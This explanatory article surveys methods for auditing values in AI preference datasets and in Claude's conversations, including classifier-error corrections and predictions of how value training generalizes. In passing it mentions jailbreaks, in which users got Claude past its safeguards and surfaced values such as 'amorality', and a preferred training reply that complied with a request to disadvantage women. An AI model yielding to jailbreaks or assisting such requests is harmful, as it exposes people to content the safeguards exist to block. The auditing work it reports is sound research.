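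However, the labels mostly describe what the user wanted. A question about where to get a flu vaccination is labeled information seeking, and one about which branch of the military is largest is labeled wisdom and knowledge. The reason to get vaccinated is probably health, but each text could have only one label, so the vaccination question did not count toward the total for well-being. A small share can also represent many examples. In Anthropic's dataset, 1.8% is about 6,000 texts, while 0.04% of the WebGPT data is about eight.

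Reading the conversations by hand revealed a problem that the counts could not show. In one preferred reply, the model went along with a request to make society less beneficial to women. The reply was labeled "civility and tolerance" because civility was at issue, even though the reply itself was not civil. The seven categories are still used, for example in *Alignment Quality Index (AQI)* (2025), which applies them to models instead of datasets.

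### Which values do the preferred replies favour?

The shares for preferred and rejected texts are almost identical, but this doesn't show that people's choices were unrelated to values. The two texts in a pair contain the same conversation up to the last reply. The classifier also received at most 128 tokens of each text, so in longer conversations it may not have received the last reply at all. An audit of what people preferred has to compare the two replies directly.

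Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) came closer to doing this in *Value Drifts*. They defined a model's values as its stances on topics such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o judge whether each text supported, opposed or was neutral towards the topic. In Anthropic's dataset and another popular one, UltraFeedback, the preferred and rejected replies usually differed little in stance and more in length, tone and style.

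Other audits found that style matters. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) found that educational content and clearly separated sections were among the best predictors of which reply people preferred in Anthropic's dataset. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that people favoured longer answers in all three of the newer collections of human choices it examined, and more polite answers in two. In the third, which came from a public site for comparing chatbots, politeness made almost no difference.

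Bhatia and colleagues also tested what models learn from such data. Before preference training, developers usually fine-tune a model on example answers, and this stage largely determined the models' stances. In WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, 72% of the relevant examples were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. On immigration, a small Llama model became much more neutral after training on WildChat and more supportive after Alpaca. Preference training on the two standard datasets then had little further effect.

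The researchers next wrote pairs in which one reply supported a position and the other opposed it. Training on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, raised the same model's average probability of supporting immigration by 0.53, while another method hardly changed it. An auditor who wants to predict a model's values should therefore examine both the example answers and the preference data, and look for contrasts within pairs as well as overall shares.

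A contrast may still be partly noise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from feedback data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), and the majority's verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. The 2024 findings may also not hold for newer datasets. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found mostly factual content in Anthropic's dataset, but more moral and interpersonal content in the later Community Alignment dataset.

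### Values in Claude's conversations

Training data is only indirect evidence of how a model will behave, so Anthropic has also looked for values in Claude's replies to users. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) defined a value as any normative consideration that appeared to influence a reply, whether or not Claude stated it. The study started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and used a language model to remove those with mainly factual answers. This left 308,210 conversations that called for subjective judgement, such as advice on changing careers.

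Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each conversation and named each value Claude had shown, using one to four words. If a user complained that their job didn't match its description and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the value might be "personal agency". This produced 3,307 distinct values, which software grouped in stages into 266, 26 and 5 clusters, using the method that Chen and colleagues later applied to Reddit dilemmas. Practical values made up 31% of all mentions, and epistemic values, which concern knowledge and reasoning, made up 22%.

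The most common values were helpfulness and professionalism, each found in 23% of the conversations. The researchers considered leaving them out, since they might seem more like job requirements than values, but kept them because a count without them would have misrepresented how Claude usually behaves.

The rarer values depended more on the task. To find these links, Huang and colleagues compared the observed number of times a value occurred with a task, O, with the number expected if the two were unrelated, E:

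residual = (O − E) / √(E · (1 − p<sub>value</sub>) · (1 − p<sub>task</sub>)),

where the two *p*s are the overall shares of the value and the task. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 mentions are of healthy boundaries and 2% come from relationship advice. Chance would produce 20 mentions of healthy boundaries in relationship advice. If there are 100, the residual is about 18, far above the researchers' threshold of 4.33. The real data did link healthy boundaries with relationship advice, and historical accuracy with questions about controversial events. The residual grows with the size of the sample, though, so with this many conversations even a weak tendency can pass the threshold.

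Claude supported the user's values in about 43% of conversations and resisted them in about 5%. Strong resistance occurred in 3%, mostly when people wanted harmful or unethical content. A few conversations showed values such as "dominance" and "amorality", which helped the researchers identify possible jailbreaks, in which users had got around Claude's safeguards.

#### How well was the method checked?

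Six reviewers checked the results on 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback and judged that the values listed for Claude fitted in 79 of them (98.8%). But, like the people who checked ValuePrism, they were judging a list they had been shown. Huang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they did not measure whether the reviewers agreed with one another.

Some cases had no clear answer. If Claude writes a prayer at a user's request, religious devotion shapes the text, but it is doubtful that devotion is therefore Claude's value. The researchers also warn that Claude may be predisposed to find helpfulness in conversations because its training emphasised it.

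The figures for users and for Claude are not comparable. To protect privacy, the researchers counted only values that users stated outright, while for Claude they also counted implied ones. Users stated no values in 55% of conversations, which is little evidence of what those users cared about.

### Four axes, three models and twenty languages

A list of 3,307 values is too long for comparing models. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* reduced it to 339 by merging values with similar meanings. The researchers sampled 309,815 conversations that involved a subjective task, drawn equally from three models and the 20 languages people used most. Claude marked each of the 339 values as present or absent in every conversation, producing about 105 million labels.

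They then looked for values that tended to occur together, after controlling for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. Four axes summarised the main patterns.

| Axis | Values at one end | Values at the other end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Accommodation, respect for preferences | Responsible guidance, harm reduction |
| Warmth or rigour | Encouragement, positive framing | Accuracy, transparency |
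| Depth or brevity | Nuance, critical thinking | Brevity, compliance |
| Candour or execution | Honesty, intellectual humility | Results, optimisation |

Together, the axes account for only 15% of the variation left after the controls. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* adds that the last two axes do not pair true opposites, since a conversation could show both depth and brevity, or both candour and execution.

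Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards deference, warmth and brevity, and often affirmed users' ideas. Opus 4.7 leaned towards caution and depth, and more often warned of risks unprompted or challenged an assumption. Opus 4.6 was closer to the average and tended to get straight to the point. The largest gap was in caution, where Opus 4.7 was 0.24 standard deviations on the cautious side of the average and Sonnet 4.6 was 0.14 on the deferential side. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random conversation with Opus 4.7 would be more cautious than a random one with Sonnet 4.6 about 61% of the time. Users could notice this difference over many conversations but would have trouble telling the models apart from a single conversation.

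Claude's replies were warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of its quality. The company doesn't know how much of the variation comes from imbalances in the training data, or how much of it users would want, since conversational norms also differ between languages.

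In both studies, Anthropic used its own model to examine its own product. Sonnet 4.6 assigned the labels in the second study, including those for its own conversations. Anthropic points out that the results match how its staff and users describe the models, but, as The Decoder notes, this is not an independent check. Outsiders can't repeat the work without the private conversations, but they could apply the published prompts to public conversations and have another company's model assign the labels.

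Anthropic has also compared its models with other developers' models on more than 300,000 generated scenarios. It scored replies using a rubric for each value, from 0 for strong opposition to 6 for strong support. In a scenario about pricing, Claude Opus 4 argued for equal access and GPT-4.1 stressed profitability. With generated scenarios, unlike real conversations, every model answers the same question, but the scenarios may not resemble what users ask.

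### How errors distort the counts

Classification errors can shrink the measured difference between two datasets, as in Yeste and Rosso's example of manifestos and news. Suppose that a value occurs in 20% of the texts in one dataset and 10% of those in another, and that a classifier detects 60% of the texts with the value (its recall) and wrongly flags 5% of those without it (its false-positive rate).

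| | First dataset | Second dataset | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| Correctly flagged | 12% | 6% | |
| Wrongly flagged | 4% | 4.5% | |
| Reported share | 16% | 10.5% | 5.5 points |

The gap shrinks by almost half because the classifier misses more cases where the value is common and raises more false alarms where it is rare. If *p* is the true share, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, the reported share is

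q = r · p + f · (1 − p) = f + (r − f) · p.

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

p = (q − f) / (r − f)

This is (0.16 − 0.05) / 0.55, or 20%, for the first dataset and (0.105 − 0.05) / 0.55, or 10%, for the second. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to a 1978 article by Rogan and Gladen, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it whenever a language model is the judge. Auditors can estimate *r* and *f* by having people label a sample of the texts.

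#### When the correction fails

A small sample makes the corrected share uncertain. If people label 200 texts and only 20 contain the value, the estimate of recall could easily be off by 0.1 in either direction. The corrected share for the first dataset would then be 17% or 24% instead of 20%.

The correction also becomes unreliable when *r* is close to *f*, because it divides by the difference between them. If that difference is 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the reported share becomes an error of ten points in the corrected share. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance grows with 1/(r − f)². For rare values, the corrected share can be negative. For example, a reported share of 3% with a false-positive rate of 5% would give about −4%.

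The most serious problem for comparisons is that error rates can differ between groups. Suppose that warmth occurs in 20% of both English and Hindi conversations and the classifier's recall is 0.6 in both, but its false-positive rate is 0.05 in English and 0.15 in Hindi, perhaps because it mistakes polite forms of address for warmth. It would report warmth in 16% of English conversations and 24% of Hindi ones. An auditor who corrected both figures with the English error rates would get 20% and about 35%, widening the false gap from 8 points to nearly 15. Using each language's own error rates would remove the gap, but people would have to label texts in every language to measure those rates.

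Something similar probably happened in Value Imprint. If the classifier's precision and recall for justice were about equal on Anthropic's conversations, it wrongly flagged roughly 0.4% of the texts that had other labels. At that rate, it would have flagged at least 0.4% of the WebGPT texts, but it flagged only 0.04%. Its false-positive rate must have been much lower on WebGPT, so the same correction would not work for both datasets.

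Neither of Anthropic's studies reports the error rates for individual values needed for a correction. In the first, reviewers approved 79 of 80 lists, but that doesn't show how often Claude missed helpfulness or saw it where it was absent. In the second, Anthropic tested for language bias by translating 800 conversations into eight languages, since a label that changes when only the language does is an error by the labeling model. According to The Decoder, the company could not rule out that some bias remained.

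### Predicting what else training will change

After an audit, a developer may train a model to be more honest, for example, but this can also affect how cautious or kind the model is. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tried to predict such side effects. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave, and trained open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on one value at a time.

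For DPO, one of their two training methods, they searched six public preference datasets for pairs in which one reply followed a value clearly better than the other. They found the required 4,000 pairs per value for only 49 of the 66 values. The number of such pairs is a more useful measure of what preference data lack than overall shares, because a model can learn from these contrasts.

They tested the trained models on 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommended different actions. If a model followed a value in a share *a* of the relevant scenarios before training and *a′* afterwards, the effect was

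G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the share rose, and G = (a′ − a) / a if it fell.

Suppose training on honesty increases a model's rate of cautious actions from 60% to 70%. G is then 0.1 / 0.4, or 0.25, because the training closed a quarter of the gap to 100%. If the rate fell to 45% instead, G would be −0.25.

The similarity of two values' descriptions barely predicted these effects, with a rank correlation of only 0.05. Liu and colleagues got better predictions by representing each value as the difference between the model's internal numbers for replies that follow the value and those for replies that oppose it. The best methods based on these internal numbers reached a correlation of 0.45. The highest possible correlation was about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions and the effects of training may not be.

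The same measure helped predict how firmly a model would keep to its training. The researchers trained one model on 64 sets of six values, then inserted a message that made it look as though the model had already acted against them. Models were more likely to return to their trained values when those values were more similar internally, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the values' descriptions did not significantly predict this.

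These results also matter for how auditors group values. Huang and colleagues had sorted Claude's values into 266 clusters by the similarity of their wording. Liu and colleagues regrouped those clusters by their internal representations in an open model, which produced four groups they called attunement, rigour, stewardship and integrity. On the constitution's values, the new groups matched the effects of training 2.6 standard deviations better than random groups did, while the original grouping was about 1 standard deviation better than random. A developer who finds too little of one value in a dataset therefore can't assume that adding examples of a similarly named value will make up for it.
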